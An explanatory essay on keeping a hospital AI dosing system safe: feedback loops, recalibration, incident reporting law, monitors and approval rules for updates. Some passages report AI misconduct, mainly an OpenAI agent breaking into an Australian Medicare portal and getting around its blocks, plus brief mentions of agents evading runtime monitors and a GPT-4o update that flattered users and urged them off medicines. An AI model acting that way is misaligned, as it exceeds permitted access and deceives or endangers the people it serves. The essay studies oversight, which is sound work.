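Even scores that settle can leave patients worse off. Suppose pharmacists respond gradually, so that the injury rate is 0.40 − 0.5ρ. Version 1 gives a score of 40 per cent and 20 per cent of patients are injured. Version 2 gives 20 per cent and 30 per cent are injured. Later versions settle at 26.7 per cent, where the score exactly matches the injury rate. The model is now perfectly calibrated, and a third more patients are injured than under version 1. (Both examples assume that a lower dose does no harm of its own. If it also left infections untreated, fewer warnings might sometimes be better.)

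The opposite feedback loop makes a bad prediction look right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these records, it predicts a survival rate of zero for such patients. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, but the records can't show this because none of them received it.

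One hospital tool can also spoil the records that another needs. Belli (2023), in *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, describes a simulation with 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems, which examined retraining a model after use, building a new model where another was already in use, and running two at once. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), models that predicted kidney injury and death could impair themselves and each other. The dosing vendor might therefore draw the wrong conclusion from records changed by a sepsis alert that it did not make. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Akhil Vaid, one of the researchers, recommends that hospitals keep track of every patient affected by a prediction.

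A gap between predictions and outcomes is therefore ambiguous once a system is in use. In the Silesian study, the model predicted too many deaths, and feedback can't be the reason because the researchers only ran it on old records. If a deployed model showed the same gap, patients might have become healthier or the model's warnings might have saved them. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, also warn that a model that affects outcomes can appear to get worse while working as well as ever. The hospital should correct the model if patients have become healthier, but if the warnings are saving them, correcting it would lead to more deaths.

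### Remedies for decay

Withdrawing the system is the quickest remedy and needs no new data. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43 per cent early in the pandemic; its users temporarily switched it off. When a system is withdrawn, the hospital loses whatever good it was doing and needs pharmacists who can still work out doses without it.

If the dosing system has become unreliable only for patients over 80, the hospital can keep part of its benefit by no longer showing its recommendations for those patients. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) includes this option in a mathematical scheme for approving updates. The system may decline to make a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss, and it declines more often when performance drops are common. As long as the world changes within set bounds, the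 average loss can't exceed that fixed loss by more than a small margin. A hospital would still have to find out which patients the system fails, and it may have too few cases to do so for small groups.

Recalibration corrects the size of the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. A common method changes two numbers, a and b:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). For the last group of Silesian patients, a was −0.204, which would turn a predicted risk of 50 per cent into 45 per cent. Recalibration is easy to review because so little changes. It repaired most of the calibration error in the resistant-infection model, but in the veterans' study it stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models without restoring their accuracy. It can also help some patients more than others. The pneumonia corrections improved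 predictions more for men, who had about ten times as many operations as women, and in later years left a wider gap between the sexes than the frozen model had.

Feedback can distort any correction based on the system's own records. In the pharmacists' example, recalibration would have lowered the predicted risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, just as retraining did.

Scheduled retraining under human approval can also repair structural drift. The two Perth studies are good evidence that it works on records the model has not influenced. Neither model was ever in use, so its predictions could not have changed who was admitted. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that with records from a tool in live use, developers may end up "updating away useful signals".

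Liley and colleagues suggest keeping some patients as a hold-out group, for whom the system shows no score, so that the vendor has records the score hasn't influenced. But if ten of the 1,000 patients in the example were in that group, about four of them would be injured instead of one. Where the data allow it, Balcarcel and colleagues favour predicting the outcome under each treatment, such as a 40 per cent risk of injury at the usual dose and 10 per cent at the lower one. This requires records of similar patients who received each dose, and of why the staff chose it. If pharmacists always lower the dose for high-risk patients, the vendor soon has no recent records of such patients on the usual dose.

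Continuous learning reduces the delay between a change in the world and a change in the policy. For this reason, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argued in 2021 for prediction systems that learn in real time. At the Perth children's hospital, however, weekly retraining was not clearly better than monthly, which suggests that the extra speed may gain little. Faster updating also doesn't correct problems in the records, and a system that updated every day could go through the pharmacists' cycle before anyone noticed.

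Continual learning may not help with sudden changes, even though they seem to be the strongest reason to use it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* pointed out in 2019 that after a drug safety alert, there are no earlier data from which a system could learn the new practice. A person can add a rule to the system the same day.

### Decay rate against review time

Whether a hospital can reasonably freeze its system between reviews depends on three quantities. Two are from the earlier retraining formula: d, the monthly rise in the error rate, and L, the months a new version takes to prepare and test. The third is m, the margin by which an up-to-date version outperforms the hospital's fallback, which here is pharmacists working alone. A version is worth using until its data are m/d months old.

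Suppose the vendor starts preparing the next version on the day the hospital installs the current one. Each version's data are then L months old when it arrives and 2L months old when its replacement does. Freezing works throughout if

2 × L × d ≤ m

If L × d is greater than m, every new version is worse than the pharmacists on the day it arrives, so read-only deployment is unsuitable. Between these two limits, the hospital has to switch the system off for part of each cycle.

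Suppose an up-to-date version gets 2 per cent of doses wrong and pharmacists alone get 3 per cent wrong, so m is 1 percentage point. If preparation takes one month and a silent trial takes five, L is 6 months. The frozen system then always does at least as well as the pharmacists if its error rate rises by no more than 1/12 of a percentage point a month (about 0.08), and never does if the rate rises by more than 1/6 of a point (about 0.17). At the 0.1 points a month assumed in the earlier examples, each version would beat the pharmacists for four months and then be worse than them for two. Cutting L to 5 months would eliminate those two months without any learning on the wards.

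At the children's hospital, how long a frozen model would stay usable depends heavily on when its error grew. The error rose by 7.9 beds over about four and a half years, or 0.15 beds a month. If managers would accept two extra beds of error, a version would last almost 14 months, long enough for a six-month review. But if nearly all the growth came after January 2022, the rate from then on was about 0.3 beds a month. A version would then last only seven months, leaving about one month of use after the review. Retraining took about five minutes on the hospital's computers, so at a hospital like this almost all of the delay would come from the review.

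Feng's analysis gives a ceiling for d. If the world can shift by at most V in a month, measured by its effect on a model's expected loss, then no fixed model can get worse by more than V a month. Nobody knows V in advance, and a pandemic or a new laboratory analyser can cause a larger shift than any reasonable guess. But a hospital can estimate the ordinary rate of decay before it switches a system on by running the frozen version through several years of its own records in date order, as Williams and colleagues did. If the system decays too fast for the time between reviews, it is safer to try more frequent reviews or narrower use first. Learning on the wards would help only if outcomes arrived quickly and the vendor could separate the effect of the system's own advice from other changes.

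## What reports can show, and whether anyone acts on them

A hospital can safely keep a frozen version in use only if its reports reveal a problem before many patients are harmed. This can fail because the records lack the necessary evidence, or because evidence in the records never reaches anyone with the time and power to act on it.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the dosing system has made 1,000 recommendations and none of them has killed a patient. The risk could still be well above zero. If each recommendation has a chance p of causing a death, the chance of a clean record over n recommendations is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

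(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper limit is

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 recommendations without a death, the hospital can rule out only death rates above about 3 in 1,000. At 20,000 recommendations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 60 deaths a day. A rate of one in 100,000 would still mean a death every five days on average, and to rule out anything higher, the hospital would need 300,000 recommendations without a death, which would take 15 days.

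Small groups take much longer to assess. If only ten recommendations a day are for patients on dialysis, a month without a death among them still leaves an upper limit of 1 per cent on the death rate.

This bound assumes that staff notice every death the system causes. If they attribute half of those deaths to the patient's illness, the limit doubles to 6/n. The bound also treats each recommendation as independent, but ten doses for one patient may all depend on the same wrong weight in the chart, so it is safer to count patients than doses. Finally, the bound applies only if the policy stays the same throughout. If a learning system replaced its policy after every 1,670 recommendations, the limit for a single version could never fall below about 0.18 per cent.

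### Judging a different policy from old records

The vendor will also want to know whether another policy would have done better for the same patients. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to estimate this. The team built a Microsoft service that learns, for example, which news article to show a reader. For each decision, the service stores the situation x, the action a, the result r and the probability with which it chose that action.

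Call that probability π_old(a|x), and let π_new(a|x) be the probability that the new policy would choose the same action. The estimated average result of the new policy over n records is

V(new) = (1/n) × Σ r × π_new(a|x) / π_old(a|x)

The ratio corrects for how often the old policy took each action. If the old policy gave a certain dose to one patient in five and the new policy would give it to every patient, each record of that dose counts five times.

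Suppose 1,000 similar patients could each receive 1,000 mg or 750 mg of a drug. The result is 1 if the patient's blood level is in the target range and 0 if it isn't. The vendor wants to know what would happen if everyone received 750 mg.

| Old policy | Dose | Patients | In range | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1,000 mg four times in five | 1,000 mg | 800 | 560 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 | 0 |
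| Random, 1,000 mg four times in five | 750 mg | 200 | 160 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 800 |
| Always 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | 1,000 | 700 | 0 / 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Always 1,000 mg | 750 mg | 0 | No records | 1 / 0, undefined | No estimate |

Under the random policy, the estimate is 80 per cent in range (800/1,000) for the lower dose and 70 per cent for the higher dose. The policy that always gives 1,000 mg is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation. Its records contain no evidence about the lower dose, however many are collected.

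The gap comes from the lack of variation, not from freezing the policy. A hospital could freeze a policy that gives each dose with a fixed probability, and the deployment would still be read-only. But that would be an experiment on patients and would need the consent and supervision of a clinical trial. It would also need many records if one dose were rarely given. By Agarwal and colleagues' formula for the estimate's margin of error, a policy that gives the rarer dose 1 per cent of the time needs 20 times as many records as one that gives it 20 per cent of the time.

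Pharmacists already create some variation when they override a recommendation. But the hospital doesn't know the probability of each override, and pharmacists may act on something that isn't in the log. If they chose 750 mg mainly for patients who looked dehydrated, the lower dose would look worse than it is.

The log also has to record the recommended dose separately from the dose the patient received. Agarwal and colleagues found that companies often store only the final outcome. On the MSN news site, for example, editors sometimes locked an article in place, and a typical system would have recorded the editors' choice as if the algorithm had made it. Timing can bias the records too, because some results arrive sooner than others. The Microsoft service waits the same amount of time for every result before learning from any of them. If kidney damage takes two days to appear, a hospital that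 counted results after one day would record many harmful doses as successes.

Reports from a deterministic frozen system are therefore good evidence of where it fails, but they reveal little about what should replace it. A silent trial has the same limitation, because patients receive only the doses their doctors choose.

### More reports than staff can read

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the 20,000 daily recommendations are harmful, and an automatic monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful ones and 2 per cent of the rest. Each day it produces

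- real reports: 20 × 0.9 = 18
- false alarms: 19,980 × 0.02 ≈ 400

That makes about 418 reports a day, of which roughly one in 23 identifies a harmful recommendation. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 70 hours, or almost nine people working eight-hour shifts without a break. Two harmful recommendations a day still go unreported.

If the hospital has only three reviewers, they can read 144 reports a day. Choosing at random, they would find about six of the 18 real ones. Suppose the hospital makes the monitor less sensitive, so that it catches only 60 per cent of the harmful recommendations but flags just 0.2 per cent of the others. It would produce 12 real reports and 40 false alarms, which together take less than nine hours to read. The three reviewers could read every report, so they would find all 12 real ones, twice as many as before.

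### When reviewers are wrong

Reviewers also make mistakes, which limits how reliable the arrangement can be. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *READY or Not*, using AI agents that audit patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level. The researchers accepted answers above a chosen level and counted the rest as referred to a person.

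If c is the share of answers accepted automatically, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct, the overall reliability is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Overall reliability is a weighted average of the accuracy of accepted answers (a) and the accuracy of human review (h), so it can't be higher than both. The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that human review would get 90 per cent of cases right. In their data, the accuracy of accepted answers never reached 90 per cent at any confidence level. No policy could therefore be more than 90 per cent reliable, even one that sent every case to a person.

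In one study, researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases, using half of the cases to choose each confidence level and the other half to check it. At a target of 85 per cent reliability, every system had to send more than 90 per cent of its cases for review.

A system's accuracy was a poor guide to how much human review it needed. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8 per cent of cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5 per cent. To meet a 76 per cent target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2 per cent of cases to people and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. With 20,000 cases a day, the difference would be 1,920 reviews a day.

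Chatrath and colleagues also calculated how accurate reviewers had to be for each policy to meet the target. The minimum was 80.5 per cent of cases right for GPT-5.4 and 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5. If tired reviewers got only 80 per cent right, the GPT-5.4 policy would no longer meet the target. A hospital should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy, for example by adding old cases with known answers to their queue.

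The study also suggests that the monitor in the dosing example is more accurate than a real one is likely to be. A yes-or-no alarm that catches 90 per cent of harmful doses with 2 per cent false alarms has an AUROC of 0.94. When the researchers used stated confidence to predict whether an answer was right, the AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.71. Clinical audits and dosing are different tasks, but a hospital that relied on its system's own confidence to find errors would probably have many more false alarms or miss many more injuries than in the example.

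### Reporting incidents to an outside body

A fault that injures one patient a year at one hospital could injure about one a week across 50 hospitals. No single hospital would see the pattern, so someone has to collect reports from all of them.

The US already requires manufacturers and importers of medical devices, and the facilities that use them, to report serious events to the FDA. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a survey of such schemes, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that voluntary reporting can miss many events and leave out important details, even when the law protects those who report.

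Harm involving medical AI is also harder to report because the person reporting has to realise that software was involved. A doctor who treats the kidney injury in the vancomycin case could reasonably report a drug reaction. The report might be accurate about the drug and the injury but leave out the policy version, the old creatinine result and the fact that a system had recommended the dose. An investigator who read 50 such reports could conclude that vancomycin harms kidneys, which doctors already know. The investigator also couldn't calculate how often the system causes harm, since nobody would know how many injuries went unreported or how many patients received its recommendations.

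Automatic monitoring doesn't remove the need for people to report failures. Yan and colleagues analysed failures in cloud services that run generative AI and found that people, not monitoring software, had reported 38.3 per cent of them (cited in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

Gailmard and colleagues propose requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users report anything else voluntarily. The narrow definition matters because regulators, like hospitals, can run out of reviewers. Reports would go through existing channels where possible, so those about medical device failures would go to the FDA and those about aircraft failures to the aviation authorities. Compulsory reporting can be fast, as it is for self-driving cars, whose developers have to send US regulators crash data within one day.

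### Duties under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the deadline depends on the harm. After becoming aware of an incident, a provider has at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and 15 days to report any other serious incident.

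The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. It covers harm that has happened but not near misses. If a pharmacist had noticed the old creatinine result and stopped the vancomycin dose, there would have been no serious incident to report, although the data feed would have been just as faulty. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk fields track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used way to do so.

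Under Article 73(10) of the AI Act as passed in 2024, makers of medical devices use the Act's reporting channel only for breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already require them to report injuries. The dosing vendor would therefore report the vancomycin injury under those rules, and the forms may not have fields for the details an AI investigator needs.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, goes a little further. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An incident can count even if no one was hurt, provided a model deceived its developer to get around monitoring and substantially increased the risk of catastrophe.

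### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has had a working system for reporting near misses for decades. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with the FAA. Pilots and others can voluntarily report a mistake, and in return they get protection from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as suspension of a pilot's certificate. Outsiders can read the reports with the names removed.

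The protection gives a pilot who nearly landed on the wrong runway a reason to report it. Without it, the pilot would often be safer saying nothing, since no damage would have revealed the mistake. A pharmacist who accepts a bad recommendation and corrects it an hour later is in much the same position. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also accepts voluntary reports but offers the people who submit them no formal legal protection.

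Aviation uses both voluntary and mandatory reporting. Pilots and air traffic controllers have to report near collisions in the air, and airlines have to report many other incidents. Gailmard and colleagues credit aviation reporting with helping to reduce deaths and near misses. Aircraft and training also improved over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from reporting.

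Immunity from penalties for those who report incidents would be more appropriate for the pharmacist than for the vendor. The pharmacist knows about mistakes that nobody else saw. The vendor profits from the system and can repair it, so giving the vendor immunity too would weaken its incentive to prevent the next incident. This supports the split between compulsory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users.

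### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* details the dates given in documents that the government released in November.

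| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
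| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

The breach happened early in the morning, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

OpenAI told the agency that the model had read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

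OpenAI took up to 54 of the 88 days before the portal went offline to discover the breach. Its records were good enough to reconstruct the breach in some detail, but nobody had examined them in time. The company found it only after the Hugging Face attack in July, when it went back through what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese said an investigation would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

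OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies the full details, and conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The agency didn't need a complete account to protect itself, since its own testers confirmed the flaw and it closed the portal a week before its scheduled call with OpenAI's security team. With a short warning in August, the agency could have closed the portal about a month earlier. While the portal stayed open, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

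The Australian side took five days to act after the email arrived. OpenAI had sent it to a public tip-off inbox that the agency's staff checked once a day. They found it after almost 36 hours, began checking the claim after the weekend, and first rated the incident as low impact. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until a member of the minister's staff asked whether the agency had contacted it.

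The government had its own reasons to control when the news came out. Staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. By then, according to an email from the minister's office, OpenAI had promised to disclose incidents within six business days once they were "ready for disclosure", a deadline that did not limit how long the company could take to get ready.

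Existing legal deadlines might not have helped. By OpenAI's account, nobody was hurt and no service was disrupted, so the breach would probably not have counted as a serious incident under the EU's definition or a critical one under California's. A duty to report unauthorised access, whether or not it caused harm, would have covered it. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did.

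The case is a single incident with no known injury, so it can't show how often reports arrive late. It does show that detailed records are of little use if nobody reads them, and that the person who discovers a problem may not be the one who can fix it.

### Detecting harm without preventing it

A monitor that receives only logs can detect violations but can't prevent them, because even a prompt report arrives after the event. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, therefore treat after-the-fact monitoring as a fallback. They prefer a monitor that examines each action before the agent carries it out and can block it. An organisation may have to rely on logs, for example if it rents an agent from a company that gives customers no way to intervene.

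They also argue that the monitor has to consider an action together with the ones before it. Suppose the dosing agent raises a patient's dose from 1,000 to 1,250 mg at nine o'clock, then at eleven shortens the interval between doses from 12 hours to 8. Either change alone might be acceptable, but together they raise the daily dose from 2,000 to 3,750 mg.

In their scheme, each rule gives a probability, π_j, that the proposed action would break it. The monitor combines these into the chance that the action would break at least one rule:

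v = 1 − (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × …

The formula treats the rules as independent, so if one rule gives 10 per cent and another 20 per cent, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. A hospital that blocked every action above 25 per cent would stop this one, although it would not have done so under either rule alone. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it does not show how well anyone could estimate these probabilities.

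The objection is right about errors that a hospital can't undo. If one recommendation could kill a patient, a report could only help to protect the next patient, so the hospital needs a limit that blocks the recommendation, such as a maximum dose built into the pump.

But a monitor can block only what its rules cover, and hospitals need reports to find the rules they are missing. The vancomycin dose, 1,000 mg every 12 hours, was ordinary, so a maximum-dose rule would have allowed it. Once the incident record had exposed the late data feed, the hospital could add a rule that blocks any dose based on an old creatinine result.

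Blocking can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent able to write and run code might get around the monitor, and Albanese said the agent in the Medicare case had found a way around the portal's blocks. Human approval can fail too. Kaptein and colleagues warn that reviewers under time pressure may approve almost anything, and in the vancomycin case the pharmacist accepted the dose three minutes after the system recommended it.

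Reports prevent more harm when people act on them quickly. An error that injures 20 patients a day will injure 60 if the hospital stops it after three days. If stopping it takes 88 days, as closing the Medicare portal did, it will injure 1,760. A frozen system with reports is a reasonable starting point if no single error can be catastrophic, or if fixed limits block the errors that could be. Otherwise, reports do not provide enough protection.

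### The power to stop or restrict the system

Manheim and Homewood's earlier point was that oversight prevents harm only if some form of control can act on its conclusions. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list the controls that a developer of advanced AI models should have ready before a deployed model causes trouble. Each has an equivalent for the dosing system:

| Restriction | What the hospital could do |
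|---|---|
| On users | Withdraw the system from a ward that keeps misusing it |
| On how often people use it | Limit the number of recommendations a day |
| On features | Hide recommendations for vancomycin |
| On types of use | Allow it only for adults with stable kidney function |
| Complete shutdown | Go back to pharmacists working alone |

If the hospital can't hire more reviewers or improve the monitor, it can still have every report read by limiting the system's daily recommendations. Three reviewers can read 144 reports a day, but 20,000 recommendations produce 418. A limit of about 6,900 recommendations a day would reduce the number of reports to about 144.

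An organisation has to prepare if it wants to use these restrictions quickly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping control of access to the model, deciding what will trigger each restriction, naming the people who can order it, and arranging a fallback for users. For the hospital, control of access means having its own off switch so that it doesn't have to call the vendor.

They also warn that a company may hesitate to restrict its own product because of the cost, the legal risk and the damage to its reputation. A hospital faces similar pressure if the system saves it money. Whoever has the power to stop the system should therefore not be responsible for those savings.

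Triggers are especially useful for problems that no single report would reveal. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting reports from the people a system affects and agreeing beforehand which patterns will lead to action. For example, the hospital could decide to hide the system's recommendations on any ward where pharmacists override more than 15 per cent of them in a week, and to keep them hidden until someone finds out why.

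Dai and colleagues' main example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the updated model encouraged people to stop taking their medicines and agreed with conspiracy theories. About a week later, OpenAI restored the earlier version. The complaints led to quick action because many people noticed the same problem and OpenAI could reverse the update itself. Dai and colleagues point out that social media would be much worse at revealing a fault that affected few users or did not make an entertaining post. A dosing error in dialysis patients would probably fit both descriptions.

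The FDA can also order the recall of an unsafe device, but it first has to learn of the problem and build a case. So someone on every hospital shift needs the authority to switch the system off on suspicion alone. In the vancomycin case, that person could have stopped the recommendations on 16 March, when the kidney injury appeared, and looked for the faulty data feed afterwards.

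## What must be in place before learning is switched on

A hospital that reads the dosing system's reports and can switch the system off at any hour might reasonably want to let it learn. The hospital would then have to accept or reject a series of updates, perhaps for years. A test that works well for a single update can fail when it is used repeatedly, so the hospital needs a rule for the whole series.

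### Small losses that add up

Suppose the dosing system also warns pharmacists when a patient is likely to suffer kidney damage. Version 4.2 has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, so it catches 90 in every 100 such patients. The hospital accepts an update if its sensitivity is no more than 1 percentage point below that of the version in use. The vendor then proposes ten updates, each a little cheaper to run and 0.8 points less sensitive than the one before. All ten pass, and the sensitivity is now

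90 − 10 × 0.8 = 82 per cent

Out of every 1,000 patients heading for kidney damage, the system now misses 180 instead of 100.

Drug researchers often test a new drug by checking that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the latest, a string of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first. Researchers call this "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, study the same problem in medical software. They think the risk is greater there, because a company can change software quickly and see how each update performed before it designs the next.

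Bio-creep can happen in good faith, for example when a developer wants a simpler model that uses fewer inputs, or fits the training data too closely several times in a row. But Feng and colleagues point out that drug companies have also changed their products for commercial reasons, since competitors struggle to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

Requiring each update to improve something does little to prevent a gradual decline in performance. Feng and colleagues consider a rule that accepts an update if it is better on at least one measure and not much worse on any. With a margin of 5 points, an update could lose 2.5 points of sensitivity and gain 1.25 points of specificity by raising fewer false alarms. The next update could gain 1.25 points of sensitivity and lose 2.5 points of specificity. Both would pass, and the system would be 1.25 points worse on each measure.

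Chance causes trouble too. A test with a 5 per cent error rate approves one in 20 of the updates it should reject. If the vendor proposes 20 bad updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

With monthly updates, that would take less than two years. With daily updates, it would take less than three weeks.

### Error limits for a whole series

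Feng and colleagues propose two ways to measure errors across a series of updates. Both count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version, even if it is close to the latest one. In the example, the second update would already be a bad approval because it is 1.6 points less sensitive than version 4.2.

The first measure is the bad approval count, the average number of bad approvals expected in a recent window of time. If the window is 15 months and the limit is 0.2, the hospital should expect at most one bad approval in every five windows.

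The second measure suits a hospital that will tolerate an occasional dip if the system improves overall. It uses two ratios:

bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

A benchmark is an approved version that has also passed a test for being better than the previous benchmark, and a bad benchmark is one that isn't really better. One bad approval alongside three new benchmarks gives a ratio of 1/4. Feng and colleagues divide by benchmarks because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions. (Their procedure limits the expected top of each ratio divided by the expected bottom, which is easier to control than the average ratio.)

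To stay within either limit, they compare each proposed version with all the approved ones, starting with the oldest, and stop at the first failure. They also treat the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses part of it, and that part becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If the hospital split a budget of 0.2 evenly over 15 monthly updates, each test could have an error rate of about 1.3 per cent instead of 5. Under the second measure, every new benchmark adds to the budget, so a vendor that keeps proving real improvements can get updates approved more easily.

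Feng and colleagues compared these procedures with simpler rules in simulations, using a margin of 5 points. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Approval rule | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Proposals improve as data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Compare with the first version only | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
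| Compare with the latest version only | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| Limit the two ratios | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% |

Comparing only with the latest version let about nine updates through while proposals were getting worse, and lost more than 7 points. Comparing only with the first version did badly in the second simulation, because the first version was weak and later ones could decline a long way before they were worse than it. The two procedures with error limits did well in all three simulations. Keeping the first version was safest when the updates were bad, but it gave up almost 40 points when they were good.

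The error limits slow improvement. In the third simulation, average sensitivity over the whole period was 82.5 per cent with either limit and 92.2 per cent with a rule that approved everything.

Both procedures also assume that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. In another simulation, each proposed version was worse on average than the one in use, but performance rose and fell in waves, so a bad proposal could look better for a while. The procedure that limits the bad approval count ended with a sensitivity of 63 per cent, while the frozen first version ended with 77 per cent. Over the whole period the gap was smaller, at 69 against 71 per cent. The assumption is still a serious weakness, because a changing world is the main reason to let a system learn. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is fairly stable before using either procedure. They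 also suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

The later method by Feng, which lets a system decline to make a prediction, deals with changing conditions more directly. It starts with many approval strategies, from very cautious to very optimistic, and shifts weight towards those that have done well on recent data. In the standard form of this technique, a strategy with total past loss L gets a weight proportional to

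e^(−ηL)

where η sets how quickly the weights respond. If η is 0.5 and the cautious strategy has lost 10 while the optimistic one has lost 12, the cautious strategy gets about 73 per cent of the weight. When conditions are stable, the method shifts weight to the optimistic strategies and approves good updates quickly.

The method can blend several versions into a single prediction, which is a drawback for a hospital. An incident record would then have to store every version's weight, and investigators could no longer trace a harmful output to one version.

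Neither method covers the dose recommendations. Feng and colleagues considered only software that informs doctors and that regulators judge on accuracy. Feng's later method excludes systems that predict a treatment's effect, since nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. The hospital could use either method for the kidney warning if it could separate the warning's accuracy from what pharmacists did in response.

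### A gate for an agent that rewrites its own instructions

An error limit must be applied to the results of a test. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an update gate for language-model agents that write new rules for themselves while their weights stay frozen. The agent may propose any rule, but separate software controls which rules are kept, and the agent cannot edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the record of approvals.

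The process has four steps:

1. An evaluator scores the agent's work after every turn. It raises a flag if a score falls more than 0.15 below its best so far, or if the score has never reached 0.5 and has stopped improving for ten turns.
2. The software leaves a notice about the problem where the agent can find it.
3. The agent looks at what went wrong and writes a rule to prevent it.
4. The gate reruns up to three stored failures and up to two protected cases, which are past sessions where the agent did well on at least one measure.

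Scores run from 0 to 1. If Δ is the change in a score when the gate reruns a case with the new rule, the gate keeps the rule only if

Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one failed case, and

Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every case

The researchers tested four models on office tasks, command-line work and customer service. Across 16 runs, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate kept 1,244. It rejected 383 after rerunning stored cases. Of those, 211 (55 per cent) had fixed their target failure but damaged something that worked before. A gate that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211.

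This is good evidence that a gate has to test each update on cases the system previously handled correctly, as well as on the failures the update is meant to fix. In the vancomycin case, a rule that lowered doses for everyone would have prevented the kidney injury, and only rerunning other patients' cases would have revealed the infections it left untreated.

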